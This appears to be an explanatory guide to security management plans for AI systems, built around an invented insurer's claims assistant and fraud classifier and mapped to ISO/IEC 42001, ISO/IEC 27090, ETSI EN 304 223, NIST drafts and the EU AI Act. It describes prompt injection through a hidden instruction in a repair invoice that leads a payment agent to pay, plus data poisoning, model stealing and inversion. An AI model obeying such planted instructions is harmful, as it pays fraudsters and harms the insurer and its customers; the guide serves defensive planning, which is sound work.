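# Security management plans for AI systems: protecting models, data and pipelines, and meeting ISO/IEC 42001

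## What a security management plan for an AI system covers

A security management plan for an AI system sets out the system's assets, the threats to them, the measures that protect them, who owns each measure, how each measure is tested, and the procedures for handling incidents. An asset is anything whose theft, loss or alteration would harm the organisation or the people it serves, such as a trained model, the data it was trained on or the password to the machine it runs on. Engineers work from the plan, and auditors check the machines against it.

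Much of the plan is ordinary information security, because AI models depend on servers, networks and user accounts as other programs do. *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page outlining the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's work on security controls for AI, closely ties the security of AI systems to that of the underlying infrastructure. Many organisations already have an information security management system, the set of policies, roles and processes for protecting information that ISO/IEC 27001 specifies. Their plan can refer to that system for matters such as laptops and door locks, and focus on what the AI adds.

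*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes securing AI components from using AI in cyber defence and from resilience against attacks that use AI. A security management plan covers only the first, though it includes attackers who use AI among the threats to the assets it lists.

### The plan and the documents around it

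"Security management plan" is a descriptive name, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not appear to require a document called that. ISO/IEC 42001 is the 2023 international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and processes by which an organisation governs its AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which is identical to the international text, requires an AI policy and an AI risk treatment plan. Its annex of reference controls adds a deployment plan and a plan for communicating incidents to users. The phrase "security management plan" does not occur in it. An organisation can therefore meet the standard without a document of this title, and the title alone does not count towards passing an audit. The practical reason to write one is that the security content is otherwise spread across several documents with different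 owners.

An AI policy states an organisation's intentions. Top management issues the policy, which commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and improving its AI management system. An insurer might promise in its policy to keep medical details private, but the policy would not name the server that stores them or the person who can read them.

A risk treatment plan is more concrete. It lists the controls the organisation will use to address each risk it has assessed. A control is any technical or organisational measure that maintains or changes a risk. Designated managers approve the list and accept the residual risk, which is the risk left after the controls are in place. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the list covers AI risks of every kind, including unfair decisions and stolen files, so in that respect it is broader than a security management plan. It need not describe the system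 or include instructions for responding to a break-in.

The existing document most similar to a security management plan for an AI system is the US federal government's system security plan. A government-wide circular on managing information and the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 require federal agencies to keep one for their systems, and others may follow the same guidelines voluntarily. The public draft of NIST's current guidance, *Developing Security, Privacy, and Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Plans for Systems* (Licata, McWhite and colleagues, 2025), describes the plan as a record of a system's security requirements and the protections, planned or in place, that meet them. The plan covers everything inside an "authorisation boundary", meaning all the components that a named official authorises for operation. Approval of the plan is separate from the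 official's decision to authorise the system to run.

NIST's announcement, *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*, covers the system security plan alongside a privacy plan and a plan for supply chain risks (the "C-SCRM" of the title). The 2025 draft lets an organisation merge all three, and NIST published the final version on 30 June 2026. Merging the plans makes sense for AI because a model downloaded from an outside publisher is a supply chain matter when it arrives and a security matter from then on. A plan that covered only one of these would miss some of the risks.

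### An invented insurer, and the vocabulary it needs

The company and figures in this example are invented. The company is an insurer with 400 staff and two AI systems, a claims assistant and a fraud classifier. Both systems run on computers rented from a public cloud provider.

The claims assistant is a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. During training, software adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples it receives. These numbers, called weights or parameters, are stored in files. The assistant has 8 billion of them. The insurer started with an open-weight model, one whose publisher lets anyone download the weights, and fine-tuned it on 40,000 past claims. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specific dataset. When a claimant writes in, the model computes an answer, a step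 called inference, which doesn't change the weights.

Two additions make the assistant useful but also mean that more can go wrong. First, it searches a retrieval store, a collection of documents from which a model takes material for its answers. This one holds policy terms and handling guides. Second, it can pay out up to €500 without a human decision, which makes it an AI agent, a model that can act through tools such as a mail account or a payment system.

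The fraud classifier labels incoming claims as suspicious or unsuspicious, and the insurer retrains it every month on 5,000 new claims. Under NIST's categories, the classifier is predictive AI, while the assistant is generative AI that can act as an agent.

Each AI system depends on a pipeline, the chain of data, code, tools and machines that trains, tests and deploys its model. The pipeline needs its own protection because an attacker could use it to reach the training data or the model's parameters without touching the system that customers use. *Development-time threats*, guidance from OWASP, a volunteer organisation for software security, warns that a malicious component in the development tools, even in the training framework, could gain this access.

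Information security, as ISO/IEC 42001 defines it, preserves three properties of information.

- Confidentiality means that only people and programs with permission can read the information. The insurer loses it if a claimant asks the assistant about a broken wrist and receives details of another customer's injury.
- Integrity means that information stays accurate and complete, and that nobody changes it without permission. If someone relabels fraudulent claims as honest ones in the month's batch of 5,000, the classifier can learn to let similar claims through.
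- Availability means that information and systems work when authorised users need them. A flood of very long requests can occupy the rented processors until genuine claimants get no answer.

A plan has to treat confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, because an attack on one may leave the others intact. For example, a thief who copies the weights of an insurer's claims assistant breaches only confidentiality. The insurer's copy keeps answering claimants as before, so the theft can't be detected from its behaviour.

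### Where AI differs from ordinary software

A model's weights can be the most expensive thing a company owns, and anyone with access can copy them as a single file. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. If the company trained the model from scratch, a thief with suitable hardware can run it without paying for the data, computing time and staff that went into it. The insurer's base model is free to download, so secrecy protects only what fine-tuning added. But that addition came from 40,000 customers' claims, and exposing it could cost more than the computing time did.

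Data as well as code determine how the system behaves, so change control that covers only code will miss changes made through data. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 makes the same point about data when it contrasts machine learning with logic that humans write, and adds that the shift changes how organisations develop, justify and deploy systems. In ordinary software, a reviewer can read the lines that a programmer changed. The insurer's fraud classifier can behave differently in April than it did in March, with no change to its code, because it was retrained on 5,000 new claims in between. The retrieval store needs no training, so someone who edits a handling guide can change the assistant's answers the same day.

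A model's answers can also reveal its training data. A conventional claims database can check whether a user may see each record, but a model's weights contain no separate records to attach permissions to. A model trained on 40,000 claims may therefore repeat fragments of them to someone who asks in the right way. A rival could also collect answers in bulk and use them to build an imitation. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of the standard lists model inversion (recovering information about training data from a model's outputs or weights) and model stealing among the threats specific to AI, but leaves the explanation of both to other works.

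Finally, a language model does not reliably separate instructions from content. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in the content the model processes. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the problem in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. A programmer can set up a database query so that the engine never treats a user's input as a command, whereas a language model receives the developer's instructions and the customer's document as one run of text and predicts what comes next from all of it. His example is a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to make the screening model approve the candidate. The insurer's equivalent would be a repair invoice with a hidden instruction to pay.

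David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy, though he lists methods that make the attack harder. If he is right, the plan cannot record it as solved, whatever product the insurer buys. The insurer has to limit the damage with controls outside the model. For example, it can set a €500 payment limit in the payment software, where the limit holds regardless of what the assistant has read. If the limit is only an instruction to the assistant, other text may override it.

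### What each organisation must write itself

How much of the plan an organisation writes from scratch depends on where its model comes from. Suppliers and customers see different parts of the same system, so the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes separate implementation guidelines for AI customers and model providers. ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for an organisation to determine its role for each AI system, and the standard's guidance calls for documenting every party involved and that party's responsibilities.

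An organisation that trains its own model has to write every part of the plan, because only it knows where the training data came from, who could alter them, which machines held the weights and which tests the model passed. If the plan omits the pipeline, customers cannot supply the missing information themselves.

An organisation that adapts someone else's model cannot fully inspect the decisions behind it, so it relies on the publisher's documentation for the base model. Its own plan has to record which version it obtained, where it came from, and how the organisation checked the file. The organisation must also write the parts of the plan that cover the fine-tuning data, adapted weights, retrieval store and agent's permissions, since these are its own work.

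The buyer of a finished service usually holds no weights and runs no training pipeline, so those entries only describe the supplier and its contractual obligations. The buyer still has to write down which data its staff may send to the service, who holds accounts, what the service may do in the buyer's systems, and whom to call when something goes wrong. The supplier cannot write these parts because it does not know how each customer uses the service, such as whether a customer has connected the model to a payment system.

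Some controls are shared by two parties. For example, the cloud provider may encrypt the insurer's disks while the insurer decides who holds the keys. Licata and colleagues want the plan to identify who is responsible for each shared control and which part each side supplies. This is sensible advice for AI, where a phrase such as "the provider handles security" can hide the fact that nobody operates a control.

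The insurer has more than one role because it adapts the model behind its assistant, trains its fraud classifier itself and buys computing power from the cloud provider. One plan can cover both the assistant and the classifier, but it needs separate entries for each system's data and weights.

### The parts of the plan

ISO/IEC 42001 lets the extent of documentation vary with an organisation's size, the complexity of its processes and the competence of its people, so a company of 400 can keep its plan short and refer to other documents for detail. NIST now encourages replacing static documents with machine-readable plans that draw on live data. The insurer has good reason to do this because its classifier changes twelve times a year, and an asset list typed up each January would be out of date within a month.

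The table sets out the plan in eight parts. The American draft divides a system plan into thirteen elements, none specific to AI, and leaves much of the detail on risks and incidents to separate documents.

| Part | What it contains | Example from the invented insurer | Counterpart in the draft by Licata and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The systems, locations and suppliers that the plan covers, and what it leaves to other documents | Claims assistant and fraud classifier with their pipelines in the public cloud; general security documents cover offices and laptops | System description; authorisation boundary |
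| Assets | Everything that needs protection, with its location and version | Both sets of weights, 40,000 past claims, monthly batches of 5,000, retrieval store, access to the payment system | Component inventory; information types |
| Risks | What could happen to each asset, how likely it is and how much harm it would do | A hidden line in an invoice triggers a payment | Impact levels for confidentiality, integrity and availability; separate risk assessment reports |
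| Measures | Controls in place or planned, with their status | Payment software refuses any sum above €500, whatever the assistant requests | Control implementation details |
| Owners | A named person for each asset and each measure | Head of claims for the assistant; head of data science for the classifier | Roles and responsible personnel |
| Tests | How and when someone checks that a measure works, and what counts as a pass | Each month's classifier must pass on a fixed set of claims that never enters training | No separate element; control details must allow an assessor to judge effectiveness |
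| Incidents | Who raises the alarm, who may stop the system, how staff restore it and whom they inform | The claims manager on duty can switch off payments; engineers can restore last month's classifier | Separate incident response plan |
| Review | Dates and events that trigger a revision, and a log of changes | Yearly, and whenever the base model, the payment limit or the cloud provider changes | Review and change records |

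## What ISO/IEC 42001 says about security, and what other standards add

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation must decide on security measures for its AI systems, but it does not specify most of the measures themselves. Someone writing a security management plan will need other documents for those.

Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 contain the requirements. Annex A lists 38 reference controls, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk, and Annex D explains how to combine the standard with others. Under ISO's drafting convention, a security provision is a requirement if it uses "shall" and a recommendation if it uses "should".

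### From a risk to an approved plan

Clause 6.1.2 covers risk assessment, and clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment, meaning what the organisation does about each risk. One example is the risk that the insurer's claims assistant receives a repair invoice containing a hidden instruction to pay. The figures are again invented.

The insurer first needs risk criteria, the rules that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Its management decides not to accept a possible loss above €10,000 from a single attack. Clause 6.1.1 requires such criteria but sets no amounts, which makes sense because a loss that would ruin a small firm may be trivial to a bank.

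Clause 6.1.2 then requires an assessment process that gives consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. The insurer therefore needs written scales. Without them, two people could rate the same risk differently because one is more cautious. The standard doesn't supply a scale or formula.

The process has to identify risks, estimate their consequences and realistic likelihood, and give each a level. The organisation compares these levels with its criteria and ranks the risks for treatment. The insurer's staff estimate that an attacker could submit 60 invoices for €500 each over a weekend, before anyone reviews the payments on Monday. They think an attempt is likely because fraudsters already send the company false invoices. The loss would be €30,000, three times the limit, so the risk needs treatment.

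An organisation must assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. This matters for security because people outside the organisation often suffer most from a breach. Theft of the assistant's weights, for example, could expose customers' medical details. Clause 6.1.4 requires a separate AI system impact assessment of such effects, and the organisation must consider the results in its risk assessment.

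Clause 6.1.3 leads from the ranked risks to a treatment plan:

1. **Choose a treatment.** Common options are to stop the activity, reduce the risk, share it with another party or accept it. The insurer wants to keep automatic payments, so it chooses to reduce the risk.
2. **Determine the necessary controls.** The payment software will hold any payment that would take one bank account above €2,000 in a day, until a person approves it. It will also log every payment with the document that prompted it.
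3. **Compare them with Annex A.** The log matches control A.6.2.8, on event logs. The comparison also brings up A.8.3, a way for outsiders to report harm from the system, which the insurer had forgotten.
4. **Add what Annex A lacks.** No reference control resembles the €2,000 hold, so the insurer includes it as a control of its own.
5. **Consider the guidance in Annex B.** The insurer can follow it, adapt it or implement the controls in another way.
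6. **Write the statement of applicability.** This document lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding each.
7. **Write the risk treatment plan.** Designated managers must approve it and accept the residual risk.

At the last step, the insurer may have to go back to an earlier one. With the hold in place, an attacker can take €4,000 over the two days using one bank account, or €12,000 using three, which is still above the limit. The manager who signs has to ask for another control or record why the insurer will make an exception.

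Once the plan is approved, Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry it out, check that it is effective and revise any treatment that fails. The organisation must also repeat the assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. For the insurer, raising the amount the assistant can pay from €500 to €2,000 would be such a change.

### How little the annexes contain

Organisations compare their controls with Annex A to find any they have left out, but this reveals few missing security controls. The 38 controls in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition cover policy, roles, resources, impact assessments, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of the system and third parties. The wording of the controls does not include the word "security" or require access control or encryption. An insurer could therefore go through the whole list without noticing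 that it had forgotten to restrict access to its model weights.

Some of the controls still help with security. An organisation that documents its data, tools and computing resources has the start of an asset list, and event logs can help investigators after an attack. Clause 7.5.3 also requires an organisation to protect the management system's own documents, for example against loss of confidentiality. The insurer must therefore protect its written list of weaknesses, but the clause does not mention the weights or training data those weaknesses relate to.

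ISO/IEC 42001 covers security mainly in Annex B. Two passages there mention model stealing, model inversion and data poisoning, which is an attempt to change a model's behaviour by tampering with data it learns from or consults. The table lists the passages most useful for a security management plan, including two from Annex C.

| Passage | What it contributes on security | What the insurer could put in its plan |
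|---|---|---|
| B.3.2, roles | Security as an area that can need defined responsibilities | A named person responsible for the classifier's security |
| B.6.2.3, design documents | Security threats among the design matters to document, with poisoning, stealing and inversion as examples | A note on each threat in the assistant's design file |
| B.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | A recommendation to identify AI-specific threats, with the same three examples | A threat list for each system |
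| B.7.2, data management | Security implications of sensitive data, threats arising from dependence on data, and data integrity as possible topics | Rules for handling the 40,000 past claims |
| B.7.5, data provenance | Advice to consider whether the recorded origin and history of data need checking | A decision on how to check each monthly batch of 5,000 claims |
| B.8.4, communicating incidents | A reminder that incidents can involve security or privacy, and that laws and contracts may determine whom to tell | A contact list, with a separate entry for leaked training data |
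| B.10.3, suppliers | Requirements and monitoring that reflect the risk each supplier poses, and corrective action when a component does not perform as intended | Conditions for the cloud provider and checks on the base model |
| C.2.10, security objective | Security issues beyond those of conventional information systems | A measurable security objective for each system |
| C.3.4, machine learning risks | Data poisoning as an example of a problem with data that can create risk | An entry for poisoning in the classifier's risk list |

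The recommendation in B.6.2.6 covers only the identification of threats. It includes no test for a poisoned dataset and no limit on how many questions a customer may ask a model. Neither list of examples includes prompt injection, although both are open-ended. For an insurer whose assistant can make payments, prompt injection matters more than any of the three named threats.

Once the insurer has recorded theft of its model weights as a risk, the standard requires it to choose a treatment, and a manager has to accept whatever risk remains. According to a note in the standard's definitions, the statement of applicability should reflect every identified risk and the controls that address it.

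Annex B's status can confuse readers because the standard labels the annex "normative", which many people take to mean binding, but words its guidance as "should". The annex also restates the controls from Annex A with "should" in place of "shall". The data preparation control, B.7.6, keeps "shall", probably because of an editing slip.

Clause 6.1.3 requires an organisation to consider the guidance in Annex B. The annex's introduction allows the organisation to modify that guidance or define its own way of implementing a control, and the statement of applicability need not justify leaving guidance out. An auditor can reasonably ask whether the insurer considered B.6.2.6, but the insurer does not fail merely because it identifies threats by another method.

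### Division of labour or gap?

ISO/IEC 42001 appears to leave conventional security to other standards by design. Its introduction states that organisations are expected to concentrate on features unique to AI. Annex D notes that an AI system also contains ordinary technology, and that organisations should manage security across the whole system. It describes integration with other management system standards as essential, and suggests an information security management system under ISO/IEC 27001 for organisations that want to treat security as systematically as they treat AI.

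Encryption protects a disk the same way whether it holds model weights or payroll records, so a second set of rules for AI would add work and could contradict the first. The two standards also share a structure and core definitions, so the insurer can run one programme of internal audits and one management review for both.

Annex D is informative, so organisations do not have to follow its suggestion that they "can" implement ISO/IEC 27001. This is a weakness, because a company without security specialists could assess its risks in good faith, overlook theft of its model weights, and leave them in a folder that every employee can read. Nothing in Annex A would reveal the mistake. The company might then obtain a certificate for a well-run management system despite having poor technical defences.

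ISO/IEC 42001 has a strong procedure for dealing with risks already on an organization's list, but offers limited help with finding others. Clause 6.1.3 requires all the controls necessary for the chosen treatments, wherever they come from, and clause 8 requires checks on whether they work. An auditor who knows security could therefore object to the open folder, but this safeguard depends on someone noticing the risk.

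The division of labour therefore works for an organisation that runs both management systems and includes its AI in the scope of each, but it leaves a gap for others. A customer who relies on a supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should ask whether the supplier is also certified to ISO/IEC 27001, and whether that certificate covers the machines that hold the model and its data. A certificate limited to the supplier's head office would be little evidence that a training pipeline in the cloud is secure.

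### Standards that supply the missing controls

ISO/IEC 27001 is the natural place to start. It has its own annex of reference controls, including access control and cryptography, and ISO/IEC 27002 gives guidance on implementing the controls. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, lists a 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, the overview of the series, and recommends learning its concepts before implementing ISO/IEC 27001.

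These standards were not written specifically for machine learning, so they leave some AI threats uncovered. For example, access control can stop a stranger from editing the insurer's monthly training data, but it can't stop a fraudster from submitting misleading claims through the normal website so that the classifier learns from them.

#### ISO/IEC 27090: guidance on AI threats

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, on 14 October 2026. The standard is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. It describes the consequences of threats throughout a system's life cycle and ways to detect and mitigate them.

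*ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on the independent specialist website ISO27001security, outlines the standard's contents. Clause 5 applies information security to AI, clause 6 describes types of compromise, and clause 7 covers mitigations and how they interact. One annex maps attacks to assets and life cycle stages. Another covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, and a third covers federated machine learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data.

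The standard covers at least a dozen threats and gives each about a page. They include data and model poisoning, model stealing, model inversion, prompt injection, evasion and membership inference. In evasion, an attacker crafts an input so that a model misjudges it, such as a false claim worded to look honest to the fraud classifier. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

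For the insurer, ISO/IEC 27090 is a better checklist of AI threats than Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. But it contains guidance rather than requirements, so an organisation cannot demonstrate conformity with it. It also gives each threat only a page, which is too short to specify a complete defence.

ISO27001security criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely disregarding accidents and insiders. If that is right, the insurer should not take its whole risk list from the standard. The list could leave out a data scientist with legitimate access copying the assistant's weights, or an engineer deleting them by mistake.

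#### ETSI EN 304 223: baseline requirements

ETSI, a European standards organisation for information and communications technology, has set requirements rather than just guidance. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, groups them under 13 principles. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on earlier government work, including guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies.

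The principles follow a system from design to disposal. The right-hand column below matches them to the parts of a security management plan.

| Phase | Principles | Where they fit in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Raise awareness of threats; design for security as well as function and performance; evaluate threats and manage risks; enable human responsibility | Risks, measures and owners |
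| Secure development | Identify, track and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test and evaluate | Assets, measures and tests |
| Secure deployment | Set up communication and processes for end-users and affected entities | Incidents |
| Secure maintenance | Maintain updates, patches and mitigations; monitor the system's behaviour | Measures, tests and review |
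| Secure end of life | Dispose of data and models properly | Assets, with a disposal date for each |

Disposal is easy to forget. The insurer retrains its classifier every month, so after a year it has twelve sets of weights, each trained on customers' claims. It needs last month's set in case the new one fails, but may have no reason to keep the rest. An asset list with disposal dates would stop old copies from accumulating in unmonitored storage.

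EN 304 223 covers systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI, and excludes systems that academics build only for research. The claims assistant is clearly in scope. The fraud classifier may not be if it uses a simpler technique, such as decision trees, though most of the principles would still be useful.

ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. An ETSI specification, TS 104 216, explains how to assess a system against the standard. ETSI (2026) announced the standard in January and, in the same announcement, promised a report applying the principles to generative AI.

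National adoption does not make EN 304 223 law. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated directives or regulations. The insurer can use the standard as a baseline or write it into contracts, but should not treat it as proof of compliance with the EU AI Act.

#### NIST's profile and overlays: still drafts

NIST's contributions are less mature. The preliminary Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues arranges AI considerations under the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It assumes an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme, so, like ISO/IEC 42001, it depends on conventional security.

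Public comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records that participants at a workshop that month raised basic issues, including governance, inconsistent terminology and whether the profile would remain stable. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. The project's current page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

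The control overlays should eventually be more practical. An overlay adapts controls from a larger catalogue to a particular kind of system. In this case the catalogue is SP 800-53, NIST's general collection of security and privacy controls. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model;
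- using and fine-tuning predictive AI;
- using a single AI agent;
- using several AI agents together;
- security controls for AI developers.

The insurer would need the first three overlays for its two systems, but none is ready. The project page has a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay from January 2026.

The names of both projects have changed. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US federal departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". On 20 October, NIST renamed the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) as Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). Older documents keep their original titles, so a full search for the guidance needs both names. The work still covers ordinary predictive models, not only unusually powerful systems.

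A plan written now can use the NIST drafts for ideas, but should record the date and version of anything it borrows. The insurer would do better to base its list of measures on ISO/IEC 27001 and EN 304 223, use ISO/IEC 27090 to check for missing AI threats, and revisit the overlays when NIST publishes them.

### What the law requires

Most of these standards are voluntary, but some organisations also have legal duties. In the European Union, Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must address poisoned data and pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

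High-risk systems include AI for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

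The insurer has to check its uses against the list, which includes assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The claims assistant and fraud classifier do neither, so Article 15(5) probably does not apply to them. The plan should record this conclusion and require a review of it if the company starts using the classifier's scores to price health cover.

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, in practice the largest models, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it depends on. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

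A rough calculation shows how far the insurer's model is from that threshold. Engineers commonly estimate training operations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the pieces of words from which a language model learns. If the publisher trained the 8-billion-weight base model on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

That is about one fourteenth of the threshold, and fine-tuning on 40,000 claims adds very little. Article 55 is therefore unlikely to impose duties on the publisher or the insurer for this model, so the insurer cannot assume the law required the publisher to secure it.

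#### A draft European standard for high-risk systems

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. CEN and CENELEC, two of the bodies that write these standards, have drafted *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282) to support Article 15(5). The draft is much closer to a security management plan than ISO/IEC 42001 is. It covers the system's circumstances and assets, then vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and finally measures, tests and documentation.

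The draft divides the measures for each main threat into five kinds: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. For a poisoned training batch, the insurer could restrict who may change labels, look for unusual patterns, halt retraining, and remove the bad records and train again. It could also send large claims to a person to limit the damage from any remaining errors. The draft uses "control" only for measures like this last one, which limit or manage the consequences of an attack, whereas all five kinds would be controls in ISO/IEC 42001.

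The draft also calls for testing, including tests of resistance to poisoning, hostile inputs and attempts to extract confidential information. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use an alternative but has to justify the choice in its technical documentation. Like ISO/IEC 42001, prEN 18282 leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. An annex recommends setting up an AI management system and including AI in the information security management system.

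If the European Commission cites the finished version of prEN 18282 in the Official Journal of the European Union, providers that follow it will be presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not create that presumption by itself.

The standard is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC submitted it in May 2026 for public enquiry, the stage at which national members vote and comment. Comments in Germany closed on 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the entry for the draft from DIN, the German standards body. The catalogue gives a publication date of 12 January 2027, which would leave providers of listed high-risk systems almost eleven months before their duties begin.

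The first edition of prEN 18282 may be published with known faults. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that allows AI standards to skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry. Comments from the enquiry are then deferred to the next version. If prEN 18282 follows this procedure, organisations that adopt the first edition should expect a revision and set a date to check for it.

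## Listing the assets and ranking the risks

ISO/IEC 42001 gives little help with finding risks, so the insurer starts with a diagram of its own systems and uses it to build a risk register, a ranked list of what could go wrong.

### Following the data

The drawing traces data from collection to deletion. An engineer who knows the system draws a box for every place that stores or changes data, and an arrow for every movement between boxes. The team then lists the assets in each box, names an owner for every asset, and marks the points where outsiders can read or write. An outsider is anyone the company doesn't employ, including suppliers and the publishers of downloaded software.

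"Write" and "read" should be interpreted broadly. Claimants have no account on the machine that trains the fraud classifier, but they can write to its training data because the text of their claims goes into the monthly batch. They also cannot query the classifier directly, but a claimant who is paid within an hour can guess that the claim got a low fraud score.

| Stage | Assets | Outsiders who can write | Outsiders who can read | Owner |
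|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Claim forms, photos, invoices | Claimants, doctors, repair shops | Nobody, by design | Head of claims |
| Preparation | 40,000 past claims; monthly batches of 5,000 with their labels | Claimants, through the text of their claims | Nobody, by design | Head of data science |
| Training | Base model, software libraries, training scripts, rented machines | The base model's publisher; library maintainers | The cloud provider's administrators, depending on who holds the encryption keys | Head of data science |
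| Testing | Evaluation sets, test results | Nobody, by design | Nobody, by design | Head of data science |
| Use | Weights, system prompt, retrieval store, payment access | Claimants, and anyone whose document a claimant attaches | Claimants, through answers and payment decisions | Head of claims |
| Logging | Records of conversations and payments | Claimants, whose messages go into the log | The supplier of the logging service | Head of IT |
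| Retirement | Old weights, backups, unused accounts | Nobody, by design | Anyone who finds a forgotten storage folder | Head of IT |

An attacker can start at any of the write points without breaking in. The cells marked "by design" need testing, because one wrong setting on a cloud storage folder can make its contents public.

Network records help to check whether the drawing is accurate. Megas and colleagues suggest separating external traffic from internal traffic, and sorting internal traffic by whether it comes from people, ordinary automated processes or AI tools. They also see value in tracking traffic around model registries and dataset sources, where a supply chain attack might show up. If the insurer finds its assistant contacting an address that has no arrow in the drawing, either the drawing is out of date or something is wrong.

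### Assets that are easy to miss

Most teams will remember the model and the training data. Other assets are less obvious:

- A system prompt is the standing text that a developer places before every conversation. The insurer's contains its rules for settling small claims. Anyone who can edit it can change every answer, and a claimant who obtains it learns which claims go through without questions.
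- An evaluation set is a collection of examples for testing a model. If an attacker alters the insurer's fixed set of test claims, a damaged classifier can pass.
- Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that a search can find similar passages. They look like noise, but someone may be able to reconstruct part of the text from them, so they need the same protection as the documents in the retrieval store.
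- Logs collect whatever claimants type, including medical details, and more employees may have access to them than to the claims database.
- An adapter is a small file of extra weights that some fine-tuning methods produce instead of a whole new model. It can be a hundredth of the model's size and still contain everything that fine-tuning added.
- An API key is a password that one program uses to call another. With the key to the payment software, a thief doesn't need to trick the assistant at all.
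- Unapproved AI tools are services that staff use without the company's knowledge. A claims handler who pastes a medical report into a free chatbot has sent it to a supplier that the plan doesn't mention.

The insurer can look for unapproved tools in expense claims and network traffic, but it will probably learn more by asking staff and promising not to punish them for their answers. An update to existing software might also add AI that nobody at the insurer chose, such as automatic summaries in its email program. Megas and colleagues point out that AI features increasingly turn up inside existing systems and can be hard to identify in software bought from a third party.

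For inventories of AI used in cyber defence, the same draft lists models, APIs, keys, agents and data, along with their integrations and permissions. The list works equally well for a claims assistant. Permissions matter most for an agent, because the entry "claims assistant, version 4, can pay up to €500" is much more informative than "claims assistant, version 4".

### What an AI bill of materials records

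Software can produce part of the inventory. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, and an AI bill of materials extends it to models and datasets. Two widely used formats are CycloneDX, which came from OWASP, and SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains.

SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, has separate profiles for AI models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group of more than 90 contributors wrote them. The AI profile has 20 fields, five of them required, and covers a model's identifiers, version, licence, architecture, training and known limitations. The dataset profile has 18 fields, six of them required, including where the data came from, how they were collected and processed, and whether they include sensitive information. The group kept the required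 fields few so that real projects would adopt the format, but this means a valid file can contain very little.

Organisations can also extend CycloneDX. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) adds three fields to version 1.5: a hash of the model file, the source datasets with their access conditions, and the settings under which the model runs. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. The insurer can detect a swapped or altered file by recording the hash of its 16-gigabyte model and recomputing it before each start.

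According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, organisations often prefer SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and automating security work. *AIBoMGen* (2026) warns that the two formats are sometimes incompatible and that adoption of both kinds of bill remains limited. The insurer should therefore choose the format that its existing tools can read.

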